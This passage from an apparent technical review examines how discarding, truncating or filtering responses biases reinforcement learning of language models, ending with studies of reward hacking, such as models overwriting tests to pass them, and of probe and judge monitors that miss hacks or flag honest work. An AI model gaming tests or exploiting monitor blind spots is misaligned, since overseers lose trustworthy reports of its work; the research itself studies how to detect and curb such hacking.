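The last row of the table describes PODS, from *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025). PODS generates n responses per prompt, trains on the m whose rewards have the greatest variance, and recomputes the mean and standard deviation on those m. Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-reward responses and some of the lowest. With rewards of 0 and 1, it contains equal numbers of successes and failures if the group has enough of both.

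In the three-answer example, where A is wrong and B and C are correct, the update before division by the standard deviation is −0.25 for A, +0.19 for B and +0.06 for C, which is 1.04 times the true update. Across prompts, PODS gives more weight to those that the learner nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The group size limits this effect, because a rare success must be generated before it can be selected. When successes are very rare, generating n responses and keeping m makes the weight about n/m times what random selection would give. For example, generating 64 responses and keeping 16 raises it about fourfold.

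Partial credit changes the result for a single prompt too. Suppose A earns 0, B earns 0.5 and C earns 1. The expected reward is 0.25, and the true updates are −0.15 for A and +0.075 each for B and C. If PODS generates 64 responses and keeps four, 99% of groups contain at least two C's. From those groups, PODS keeps two A's and two C's. The update is then −0.25 for A, +0.25 for C and zero for B, even though B's reward is above average.

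Xu and colleagues also define a rule that keeps the m highest rewards, and report that it can significantly degrade performance. They attribute this to the loss of negative feedback. With the recomputed baseline, the rule removes other feedback too, because a group with at least m successes produces no update at all. When four of 16 responses are kept, this happens in 99% of groups at a success rate of 50%, whereas 55% of groups still produce an update at a success rate of 5%. The learner would therefore train almost entirely on problems it usually fails.

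In tests on models with three to seven billion parameters, PODS reached plain GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. This speed-up includes the time saved by smaller updates. In Xu and colleagues' setup, updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per processor, while generation kept getting more efficient per token up to 512. The speed-up is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't measure what the changed weights contribute.

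### Adaptive allocation

Dynamic sampling replaces a discarded group with a group for a new prompt. If the system instead redrew responses to the same prompt until their rewards were mixed, every prompt would supply one informative group and the direction of learning would change. In the earlier example of two prompts, the 5% prompt would have 0.56 times the influence of the 50% prompt instead of 0.19 times. Redrawing would divide each prompt's expected contribution by its keep rate K. When successes are very rare, K is close to G·J, so redrawing would approximately follow the gradient of log J, up to the constant factor G.

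Xiong and colleagues make this change on purpose. They replace expected reward with the average of f(J) over prompts, where J is the expected reward on a prompt and f is a chosen function. The gradient for each prompt becomes f′(J)∇J, so f = log gives a weight of 1/J. A system can apply this weight directly, but a small group of responses to a hard prompt usually contains no successes, which leaves the weight nothing to multiply. It can instead generate more responses for hard prompts, in proportion to 1/J, and add up their contributions to the gradient.

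More attempts per problem can produce many of the missing successes. On a set of training problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved 26.5% with one attempt and 81.3% with 256.

Reinforce-Ada comes in two forms. The first estimates each prompt's success rate J from past results or with a small network, generates responses in proportion to 1/√J, and applies the remaining factor of 1/√J to the advantages. The second needs no estimate beforehand and keeps generating until it has enough successes, or enough successes and failures. Waiting for one success takes 1/J responses on average. With a fixed baseline, the expected sum of the gradient contributions is still exactly ∇J/J when sampling stops at the first success. The average over the responses is less reliable, since a true success rate of 5% gives an observed rate that averages 16% under the same stopping rule.

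The practical version then keeps a fixed number of responses, half of them successes where possible, and uses the success rate of the full pool as the baseline. Xiong and colleagues say that multiplying by 1/Ĵ, where Ĵ is that rate, restores the log objective. That would be true if the method kept responses at random, but keeping equal numbers of successes and failures already gives hard prompts more weight, so the factor adjusts for difficulty a second time. When the pool has enough of both, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets about 95 times the weight of one with a 50% rate, whereas the log objective would give it 10 times. Their step-by-step algorithm omits the factor and gives about 9.5 times, but it also gives that weight to a 95% prompt, which the log objective would weight less.

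The experiments compare accuracy after 600 steps in the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 45.3% | 102 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 47.3% | not reported |
| Reinforce-Ada, estimated success rates | 46.5% | 128 |
| Reinforce-Ada, until enough successes | 46.1% | 228 |
| Reinforce-Ada, until enough of both | 47.6% | 290 |

The best variant matched GRPO with groups of 16 while training on four responses per prompt. It generated about eight to ten responses per prompt, and each step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with groups of four. In three other models, it beat that baseline by 1.1 to 1.3 points. The results support generating more responses for hard prompts, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new objective and how much came from the extra data.

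### Random selection with known probabilities

NAT, a method by Sang and colleagues, drops some tokens to save computation during the update and applies Horvitz–Thompson weights to the rest. The simplest version keeps each token with probability 0.5 and doubles the loss on the tokens it keeps. This saves little memory, because the model still has to process all the preceding text to compute a token's probability.

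The other version cuts each response at a random point and trains on the part before the cut. If the cut is equally likely to fall at any of T positions, token t survives with probability (T − t + 1)/T, and its weight is the inverse of that probability. The final token of a 1,000-token response survives an average of one in a thousand cuts and then has a weight of 1,000. These rare, large weights add noise. Always keeping only the first half is simpler, but it gives every later token an inclusion probability of zero, which no weight can correct.

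Sang and colleagues ran each version five times with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

| Tokens used in the update | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 25.7% |
| Random half, weighted | 76.8% | 24.5% |
| Up to a random cut, weighted | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| First half, unweighted | 63.3% | 19.0% |

All three partial versions use about half the tokens, so the poor result for the first half is strong evidence that the choice of tokens matters more than their number. Random cuts shortened the total step time by 36%, but in a seven-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy fell from 25.9% with all tokens to 17.0% with random cuts. The overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

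Hwang and Kim (*PS-PPO*, 2026) choose the cut probabilities to reduce this noise. For a given average length, the best probability for each position is proportional to the square root of the position's expected squared contribution, adjusted so that it never rises later in the response. They estimate the contribution from the size of the score at the model's output layer and how uncertain the final reward still is at that point. The estimates use rewards from the same group, but this causes no bias because they fix the probabilities before drawing the cuts.

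With an average of 128 tokens per response, PS-PPO scored 85.0% on MATH-500, compared with 85.2% for DAPO, and reduced update time from 3.2 to 1.8 seconds per step. A fixed limit of 512 tokens scored 83.3%, and uniformly random cuts with the same average length scored 83.6%. The gap for the fixed limit is much smaller than the one Sang and colleagues found, probably because a 512-token limit leaves shorter responses whole, whereas keeping only the first half removes the ending of every response.

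Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compared training on random tokens with training on tokens selected by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Training on a random 20% of tokens preserved 97.8% of the accuracy of training on all tokens. Training on the 20% with the lowest entropy was stable but levelled off early, and training on the 20% with the highest entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three runs scored 12.3% on AIME, against 5.8% for training on all tokens, but leaving out the collapsed runs selects on the outcome. Li and colleagues treat the three runs as a diagnostic and recommend a softer reweighting of all tokens.

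#### Branches from chosen points

A system can also select by adding responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model to match a larger one on text the small model writes. They choose up to three points in a response where the small model is uncertain or the two models disagree, and generate two new continuations from each.

Chen and colleagues prove that the new continuations give an unbiased estimate for the chosen prefix, but the prefixes are not a random sample. With one branching point, three continuations enter the loss, so the text after that point has about three times its normal influence. Weighting each continuation by one third would correct this if the point were chosen using only the text before it. But the method ranks each point against the rest of the response, so the choice also depends on later text. The extra emphasis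 may well be useful. Branching averaged 44.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.1% for seven independent responses. Both used the same correction for runaway endings.

Other methods force a particular token. Chen and colleagues mention SPOT, which inserts tokens proposed by the larger model and lets the small model continue. A forced token needs a weight that reflects how often the system forces it. If a system forces answer C in half the responses of the three-answer example, C appears with probability 0.55 and needs a weight of 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18, while A and B each need a weight of 2.

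### Why pairs matter

Weighting each response by its inclusion probability is enough to correct for the discarding if the system computes advantages on the full group before it discards anything. If it recomputes the baseline from the remaining responses, each response's contribution depends on which others were kept.

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, make this dependence explicit with a formula that they credit to earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. For a group of G responses with rewards Rᵢ and scores sᵢ, adding up over all pairs gives

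Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = G Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) sᵢ

where R̄ is the group mean. To see this, expand the product on the left. Each Rᵢsᵢ appears G − 1 times, once for every partner, and the cross terms complete the product of the two group totals. Dividing both sides by G(G − 1) turns the right side into the leave-one-out update. That update is therefore the average over all pairs of

½ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. When every reward is 0 or 1, all the learning comes from pairs of one success and one failure. In a group of four responses with one success, three of the six pairs are of this kind.

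Estimating this average requires the joint inclusion probability, which is the chance that both members of a pair are kept. Suppose a system flips a coin for each group and keeps either all the successes or all the failures. Each response has an inclusion probability of 0.5, so weighting by the inverse of this probability would double each response's contribution. But the system never keeps a success and a failure together, so the recomputed advantages are always zero, even after doubling.

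If the system keeps each response independently, the probability of keeping both responses in a pair is the product of their individual probabilities. If those are 0.5 and 0.2, the pair is kept with probability 0.1 and needs a weight of 10. If the system instead keeps a random four out of 16 responses, every pair is kept with probability 0.05. A plain average over the kept pairs is then unbiased, so random down-sampling can safely recompute its baseline.

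Pair weights are most useful when the system stops responses before they finish. The discarded responses then have no rewards, so the system can't compute the full group's baseline. In Nomand and colleagues' design, the system generates a short opening for every response, assigns each a probability of continuing, and records these probabilities before any reward is known. Dividing each surviving pair's term by the probability that both responses survive gives an unbiased estimate of the full group's update, if that probability is positive for every pair.

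The proof covers the leave-one-out update from exact samples, but not PPO's clipping or GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Small probabilities also increase the weights more here than they do for single responses, because the two probabilities in a pair are multiplied. With Nomand and colleagues' recommended minimum of 0.05 per response, a single pair's weight can reach 400.

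## How do length limits and finishing times select what is learned?

PAIR stops responses with recorded probabilities, but few other systems do. Most systems lose responses because the responses take too long, and how long a response takes depends on its content. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes a production training step in which the median response had 13,400 tokens, a tenth had more than 69,400, and 1.3% reached the 100,000-token limit. Part of this variation comes from differences between prompts, but *DARTS* (2026) reports that the longest response to a single prompt can be over ten times the average length for that prompt.

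A token limit stops a response at a fixed length, usually before it has given an answer. Closing a batch once enough responses have finished, and discarding the rest, has a similar effect. Long responses are also more likely to be discarded by rules that remove old samples, because the learner makes more updates while they are being generated.

Losing long model responses biases a sample in the same way as nonresponse in a survey. A survey will underestimate working hours if the people who work longest have no time to answer it. Weighting by length can correct for a deadline if some long responses finish in time and resemble the late ones, but it can't correct for a fixed token limit, because no responses above the limit are left to weight.

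### Short and long responses to one prompt

Suppose half of a learner's responses to a prompt are short and half are long, and that 40% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are correct. With a group-mean baseline, the expected update toward long responses is the product of the two shares times the difference in success rates, so the true update is ½ × ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.05.

Now suppose half of the long responses miss a deadline, whether or not they are correct. If the system drops the late responses before computing the baseline, a third of the remaining responses are long, and the update is ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.2 = +0.044. If it counts the late responses as failures, long responses appear to succeed only 30% of the time, and the update is ½ × ½ × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.025. The learner then moves toward short responses, although long ones are more often correct.

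Some systems count late responses as zeros in the baseline but exclude them from the loss, which gives +0.025. The last column shows how many of the long responses must be late before each rule reverses the direction of learning.

| Treatment of late responses | Update with half of long responses late | Reverses when the late share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped before the baseline | +0.044 | never |
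| Zero in the baseline, excluded from the loss | +0.025 | two thirds |
| Counted as failures | −0.025 | one third |

Dropping late responses does little harm in the original example because lateness is unrelated to correctness among the long responses. Suppose instead that two thirds of the correct long responses are late, perhaps because checking the work takes time, but only a quarter of the wrong ones are. Half of the long responses are still late, but only 40% of the remaining ones are correct, the same rate as for short responses, so the update is zero. Doubling the weight of each remaining long response restores the full +0.05 update in the original example but leaves the update at zero in this one.

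The error can also be in the opposite direction. Responses that get stuck repeating themselves finish late and are usually wrong, so dropping them makes long responses seem more accurate than they are.

### Masking at different length limits

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested over-length masking, which leaves responses that reach the token limit out of training instead of penalizing them. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B at several limits. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, masking clearly improved accuracy and shortened responses. With a limit of 20,000, models trained with masking wrote longer responses than those trained without it, and accuracy improved little.

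Responses that reached the 20,000-token limit were more often repetitive or failed to end than those that reached the 8,000-token limit, more of which were ordinary reasoning that needed more space. Counting the latter as failures would have penalized sound work, which is consistent with masking helping more at the lower limit.

The example explains why masking would lengthen responses, since it removes a penalty on long ones, but not why they became shorter at 8,000 tokens. Masking may have shortened them by reducing repetitive responses that failed to stop. In the instruction-tuned model, these made up a growing share of over-length responses during ordinary training, and masking kept that share low. Entropy may also have contributed. The sampler used top-p 0.99 and top-k 100, and under such truncated sampling, counting unfinished responses as failures tends to raise entropy, while masking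 them tends to lower it. Liu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

### Batches that fill with fast responses

Zhang and colleagues point out that closing a batch early, with only the first groups to finish, under-represents problems that need long reasoning. A system can avoid this by waiting for every candidate group to finish and choosing at random among the usable ones, but then each step takes as long as its slowest response.

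Keeping groups whole only partly protects the comparison within a prompt. A group that happens to contain only short responses finishes sooner than another group for the same prompt, so it is more likely to enter the batch.

*TAILROLL* (2026) describes a system that selects among the responses in a group. Once three of the four responses have finished, it can stop the last one and mask its partial text. In a 300-step run, the final reward was 0.763 with the full system and 0.761 without it, but the full system included other changes. Reward fell in another test, and the developers did not isolate the cause. They said the drop was consistent with stopping long responses that were still useful for training.

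#### The start of asynchronous training

Finishing order matters even when a system eventually uses every response. For example, a system might start ten short responses, which finish in the same step, and ten long ones, which take three steps, at every step. The first two batches then contain only short responses. From the third step onward, ten of each finish per step, matching the mix the system starts. The imbalance is temporary as long as the system keeps starting new work at a steady rate and discards nothing.

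DeepSeek reports this pattern in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company now uses asynchronous training for nearly all of its reinforcement learning tasks, and short responses finished first and dominated the early batches. To counter this, DeepSeek limits how many responses from each dataset the system generates at once, which controls the mix of tasks and so indirectly the mix of lengths. It also discards some of the short responses that come back early, so that the model does not overfit to very short text.

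Neither remedy corrects the bias exactly. Limits on datasets don't change the order in which responses finish within each dataset. Discarding short responses makes the mix of lengths plausible again, but the long responses that have yet to arrive are still missing. DeepSeek reports no measurements of how much either remedy helps.

How a system starts new work can prolong the imbalance. DeepSeek first tried launching several extra batches at the start and adding a full batch after each update, but this made its training metrics oscillate severely. It now starts a new prompt whenever enough individual responses have finished, whichever groups they belong to. MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the company's training system, reports a similar problem with taking whatever finishes first. Short, easy tasks dominate early in training, and hard ones arrive in clusters later. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*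 (2026) lists "windowed-FIFO scheduling" (first in, first out) as part of that system.

A stricter option is to wait for the old responses. *DORA* (2026) presents an asynchronous system with a fixed maximum staleness. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), this system moves on only after it has collected every response from its oldest parameters. This avoids dropping slow responses but can delay generation or training.

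### Discarding samples for their age

Li and colleagues study systems that discard finished responses when these pile up faster than the trainer can use them. They measure a response's age as the average number of learner updates since its tokens were generated, and separate the age it gains before it is finished from the age it gains waiting in the queue. Discarding the oldest responses, the obvious choice, is more likely to remove responses to hard problems, because these tend to be longer and gain more age during generation.

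Such a filter can raise training reward without improving the model. Suppose the learner solves half its prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5. If the filter removes half of the hard groups, the average reward in the batch rises to 0.6.

Two observations suggest that this happens in practice. In a test with fixed parameters, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have older responses. In a separate training run, discarding responses by age gave a higher training reward late in the run than synchronous training did. Neither observation directly measures what the filter removed during training, so Li and colleagues call the bias "potential".

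Their own method, PACE, counts waiting time in full but discounts the age a response gains during generation if the model has changed little on that text. It measures this change by recomputing the partial response's probabilities after a parameter update and comparing them with the recorded ones. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps.

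| Training method | Text only, 8 billion parameters | With code execution, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, oldest discarded | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In the text-only setting, discarding responses by age scored 1.9 points below synchronous training despite a higher training reward. A shift toward easier prompts would produce this result, but the remaining stale data could also explain the lower accuracy. In the code-execution setting, where the test linked age to difficulty, discarding by age did slightly better than synchronous training. The selection effect is therefore plausible, but how much it lowers accuracy is uncertain. In both settings, discarding the oldest responses was much better than discarding nothing.

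### Resuming unfinished responses

A partial rollout is an unfinished response that the system saves and continues after the next update. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts a group of eight responses for each of 64 prompts, although each step needs only 32 groups. Once 32 groups are complete, the system stops the others, saves their text and resumes them first in the next step. It keeps each group together until all eight responses are ready.

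Every response that the system starts can eventually enter training, so the deadline no longer removes the long ones, but one response may contain text from several versions of the model. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions, and no response needed more than five. The system can record each token's probability as it samples, so importance weights could in principle correct for the mixture, though they can't restore a discarded response. Text from earlier versions can still make training unstable.

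APRIL generated 22.5% more tokens per second on average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by an average of 2.1 points across 12 comparisons, but most of this came from two comparisons with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten had an average gain of 0.4 points. Zhou and colleagues report that response lengths rose sharply and suddenly in several ordinary runs but in no APRIL runs, which may explain some of the large gains. The results are good evidence that partial rollouts do little harm at this degree of staleness, and weaker evidence that they improve learning.

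DeepSeek's system also resumes responses under new parameters, and it reuses the old model's stored intermediate results for the earlier text instead of recomputing them. The next token therefore comes from a distribution that neither the old model nor the new one would produce alone.

Some systems then exclude the oldest text from the loss, which brings back part of the selection problem. DeepSeek masks tokens that are too stale, and Gholipour and colleagues note that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 can train on only the latest segment of a resumed response. The excluded text is the opening, where a response may commit to a long or short approach. If, in the example, half of the long responses resume after an update and their openings are excluded from the loss, but their final rewards still count toward the baseline, the total update toward long responses is +0.0375 instead of +0.05.

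### Regenerating slow prompts

Another approach saves only the prompts of unfinished groups. *TAILSIEVE* (Xu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts more groups than it needs and accepts the first to finish. In the next step, it generates all the responses for the unfinished groups again from the beginning, on separate, less crowded machines, so every response in the batch comes from current parameters.

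Whether this avoids length bias depends on why the groups were slow. Suppose a system starts 100 prompts with one response each, and half of the responses are long. It accepts the first 80 to finish, which include 50 short and 30 long responses, and carries over the other 20 prompts. It fills the rest of the 100-response batch by generating new responses to 20 prompts carried over from the previous step. If the prompt determines length, all 20 new responses are long, and the batch has the correct 50 long responses. If length is random, only about ten of them are long, and the batch has about 40. Discarding the slow responses would leave 30 long ones out of 80, or 37.5%, so regeneration barely helps when length is random.

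Xu and colleagues prove that the expected distribution of lengths is exactly right when the model is fixed, successive sets of prompts have the same distribution, the number of prompts carried over is constant, and the choice of which prompts to carry over depends only on the prompts themselves. Outside these conditions, they bound the error by two terms, one measuring how much the selection rule changes between updates and the other measuring the covariance between a prompt's selection and the length of its sampled response. The second term is the counterpart of survey nonresponse that depends on the answer. They did not estimate either term.

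Their measurements suggest that the error was small in the cases they tested. The prompt accounted for most of the variation in length, and prompts that drew long responses from one saved version of the model usually did so from the next. The share of groups with an average length below any given value differed by at most 5.3 percentage points with and without the method. Generation was up to 1.67 times as fast with the method, and reward stayed similar over 30 training steps. However, group averages could hide a loss of unusually long responses within groups, and matching lengths does not guarantee a matching share of correct answers. Prompts that only occasionally need a very long response are the most likely to cause such errors.

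### When the limit is part of the objective

A length limit causes no bias if the developer wants the model to answer within it. Suppose the deployed model will have the same deadline as in the example, and users get nothing from an unfinished response. Long responses then succeed only 30% of the time, and −0.025 is the correct update. Dropping the late responses would bias the update to +0.044, which would train the model to write responses that users will often not receive.

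The same rule is biased if the deployed model will have more time. A model trained with an 8,000-token limit but deployed with 32,000 may have learned to avoid long solutions that would have worked at deployment. Deadlines set by the training hardware are even harder to justify as an objective, because whether a response is late can depend on which other prompts were running at the time.

Developers can also put an explicit price on length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives a requested effort level between 1 and 100 with each prompt during training, and its reward includes the penalty

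min( C, k · reasoning tokens / reference length )

where C is the largest allowed penalty and k falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. The system compares each response only with others at the same effort level. In the example, a penalty that costs long responses 0.3 more than short ones would give the same update of −0.025 as counting the late ones as failures. But the developer would have chosen that price and could change it, and the batch would still contain the long responses.

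The cause of a missing answer matters in the same way. DeepSeek counts an attempt as a failure when the agent crashes its own software environment, which is appropriate if the model should learn to avoid such actions. Counting an attempt as a failure because an unrelated machine broke down would penalize the model for something it did not cause. This would affect long attempts most, because a breakdown is more likely to happen while they are running.

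## Can removing bad responses still teach bad behaviour?

A response can earn a high reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests that check its program instead of solving the problem. Developers can run a monitor during training, usually a small classifier or a second language model, to flag suspected hacks. They can then remove the flagged responses from the batch or lower their rewards.

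Removing a flagged response sets its inclusion probability to zero, so it has no effect on the update. Penalising the response instead keeps it in the batch with a lower reward, and the update makes it less probable. The difference matters because hacks resemble other responses that stay in the batch and may earn a full reward.

### Removing, zeroing and penalizing

Suppose 80% of a learner's responses to a prompt are honest, and a fifth of those are correct. The remaining 20% attempt a hack by overwriting the tests, and all of them pass. Half of these attempts pass only because of the hack, and a perfect monitor flags only those. The other half also contain a correct solution.

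As with short and long responses, the expected update toward attempting is the product of the two shares times the difference in mean reward. If nobody acts on the flags, every attempt earns 1, and the update is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.128. If hacks earn 0, attempts average 0.5, and the update is +0.048. If hacks earn −1, attempts average 0, and the update is −0.032.

If the system removes the hacks, a ninth of the remaining responses are attempts, and all of them are correct. The update is 1/9 × 8/9 × 0.8 = +0.079. Removal therefore encourages attempts more than giving hacks zero reward does, because it removes the attempts that failed to solve the problem but keeps the honest responses that failed. This makes attempting seem to lead reliably to a correct answer.

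The size of the effect depends on how many attempts are also correct:

| Attempts that are also correct | Hacks removed | Hacks earn 0 | Hacks earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.079 | +0.048 | −0.032 |
| 20% | +0.036 | 0 | −0.128 |
| 10% | +0.019 | −0.016 | −0.160 |

If the target is the share of correct solutions, a hack counts as zero, so the zero-reward column is unbiased. In the second row, attempts are correct exactly as often as honest responses, so training should favour neither, but removing the hacks still encourages attempts. This happens whenever some attempts are correct and some honest responses fail. Weights cannot fix it, because no hacks remain to weight. Removing every attempt, including the correct ones, would make the update zero, so it would neither encourage nor discourage attempts.

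### Hacking despite a perfect monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed this problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a response could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The reward was 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step. They ran every setting with ten random seeds.

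A response counted as a hack only if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if correctness fell below half its starting rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

A method called screening removes flagged responses from both the advantage calculation and the policy-gradient loss. With a perfect monitor based on the true labels, screening removed every hacking response, yet hacking still emerged in four of the ten seeds.

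Their explanation is that the definition of a hack didn't cover some related behavior, which stayed in the batch. Some responses overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and others overwrote the tests and failed even their own version of them. In the run they examine, these two kinds eventually made up most of the unscreened responses. The correct responses earned the full reward, and nothing penalized the hacks themselves. The failed attempts should have discouraged overwriting, so the remaining attempts were less one-sided than in the example.

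*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post by the same researchers, describes an earlier version of the experiment with 200 steps and three seeds. Without intervention, the trained model hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was 0.9% under screening and about 0% under a penalty. Hacking attempts still grew under screening, so the longer runs in the later study may have given them time to become dominant.

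The standard penalty in these experiments was 3.0, the same as the reward for passing. A flagged hack therefore earned no more than a wrong program that compiled, which corresponds to the zero-reward column in the table. The penalty worked with a perfect monitor, which suggests that hacking can be contained without extra punishment, at least when hacking attempts are not much more likely than honest responses to be correct.

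### Screening and penalties with realistic monitors

Wong and colleagues also tested two kinds of monitor without access to the true labels. One was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations and trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3-235B. On test data, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other responses. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

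With the standard penalty, models still hacked in most runs under either monitor. Final accuracy ended only slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. When screening was used instead, hacking still occurred with the probe, and the judge did no better than with a penalty.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often. Halving the penalty made it ineffective, but doubling it and scaling it to the probe's score caused 40% of runs to collapse into producing only wrong answers. In the earlier experiments, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 points more accuracy than the penalty did.

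#### The remedies

Wong and colleagues then tested several changes together on two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes to screen responses instead of penalizing them. In the medical task, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the biography task, extra reward for detail led the model to invent facts. The table gives the change in hacking compared with training without a monitor.

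| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole and lowered performance by at most 1.2 points.

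Lowering the threshold addresses the problem with the perfect monitor, because a more sensitive monitor removes many attempts along with the hacks. For the medical probe, the lower threshold raised the share of hacks caught from 18% to 75%, but it also raised false flags from 10% to 48%. However, switching the biography probe to screening slightly increased hacking. A more direct test of the explanation would repeat the perfect-monitor runs on the programming task while removing every response that overwrites the tests.

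Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs hacked when the starting success rate was 20%, but six of ten did when it was 49%, and doubling the length of training made little difference. One reason appears in the example, where raising the share of honest responses that are correct from a fifth to half reduces the update toward attempting from +0.079 to +0.049 under removal, and from +0.048 to zero when hacks earn nothing.

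### Missed and false flags

A monitor can favor hacking both by missing hacks and by flagging honest responses. In the original example, a penalty of minus one stops discouraging attempts to hack if the monitor misses one hack in five, because attempts then earn an average reward of 0.2, the same as honest responses. If the monitor catches every hack but also flags one honest response in ten, the update against attempting weakens from −0.032 to −0.013. If flagged responses are removed instead of penalized, the same false flags raise the update toward attempting from +0.079 to +0.086, because fewer honest responses remain.

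*Steering RL Training* calculates the rewards under a monitor that misses 10% of hacks at random. A hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, for an average of 0.8. An honest but wrong program earns 0.5, so hacking has a higher average reward on problems the learner cannot solve. One run with this monitor ended with a high rate of hacking. Raising the penalty from 3.0 to 4.0 would reduce the average reward for a hack to −0.10, but would also punish wrongly flagged honest programs more.

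Wong and colleagues estimate that honest responses earned an average reward of about 1.25 around the time hacking usually broke out, compared with 0.8 for hacks. But GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the average over all prompts can be misleading. With the standard penalty, hacking has a higher expected reward than responding honestly on any prompt where the honest success rate is below the miss rate plus the false-flag rate. If both error rates are 10%, the threshold is 20%, which was the learner's average success rate at the start of training.

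Most flags can be wrong early in training even if the monitor seems reasonably accurate. If 1% of responses are hacks, the probe's error rates imply that about 19 in 20 flagged responses are not hacks. Unless the false flags are random, removing them can change what the model learns about honest solutions.

#### Random and systematic errors

The pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by flipping true labels at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. When misses are random, every kind of hack has the same chance of a penalty, but a monitor that systematically misses some kinds lets them keep their full reward.

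In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of hack. They tested an extreme case, in which a monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. Penalising flagged responses eliminated the first kind, but another kind spread to about 26% of responses, and a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. In six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, both removing and penalising flagged responses left high rates of unflagged hacks. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail in this way, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

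Error rates can also change during training. The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that monitors caught a smaller share of hacks from models trained to follow a written constitution than from the original model. A miss rate measured before training or on another model is therefore a poor basis for weighting the remaining responses.

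A monitor's effect also depends on how training uses its score. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), subtracting a penalty from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three seeds with two types of monitor. Adding the penalty to the training loss mostly failed in longer runs. By step 720, none of the monitors used in the loss flagged a set of known hacks at their original thresholds, even in runs where hacking was still rare.

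### Where filtering worked

Filtering has worked well on data used before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic puzzles that Ward and colleagues used, removed all hacking examples from the initial fine-tuning data. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, while the true reward rose to about 0.78. This filter needs correct labels only once, for a fixed dataset. Penalties during reinforcement learning also suppressed hacking while preserving task performance.

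Filtering at this stage prevents the model from learning to hack before reinforcement learning begins. In the example, if 0.1% of responses were attempts, removal would produce an update toward attempting that is about 200 times smaller. However, a model can learn to hack even from a low starting rate. Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses before training, yet all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking.

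Ward and colleagues also compared perfect and partial filtering when fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Half of the original examples contained hacks. Removing all of them kept the model's hacking rate on test tasks below roughly 5%. Removing a random 20% of them left a dataset in which 44% of examples still contained hacks, and the model trained on it did not stay below that rate. The comparison used one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

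#### When perfect filtering failed

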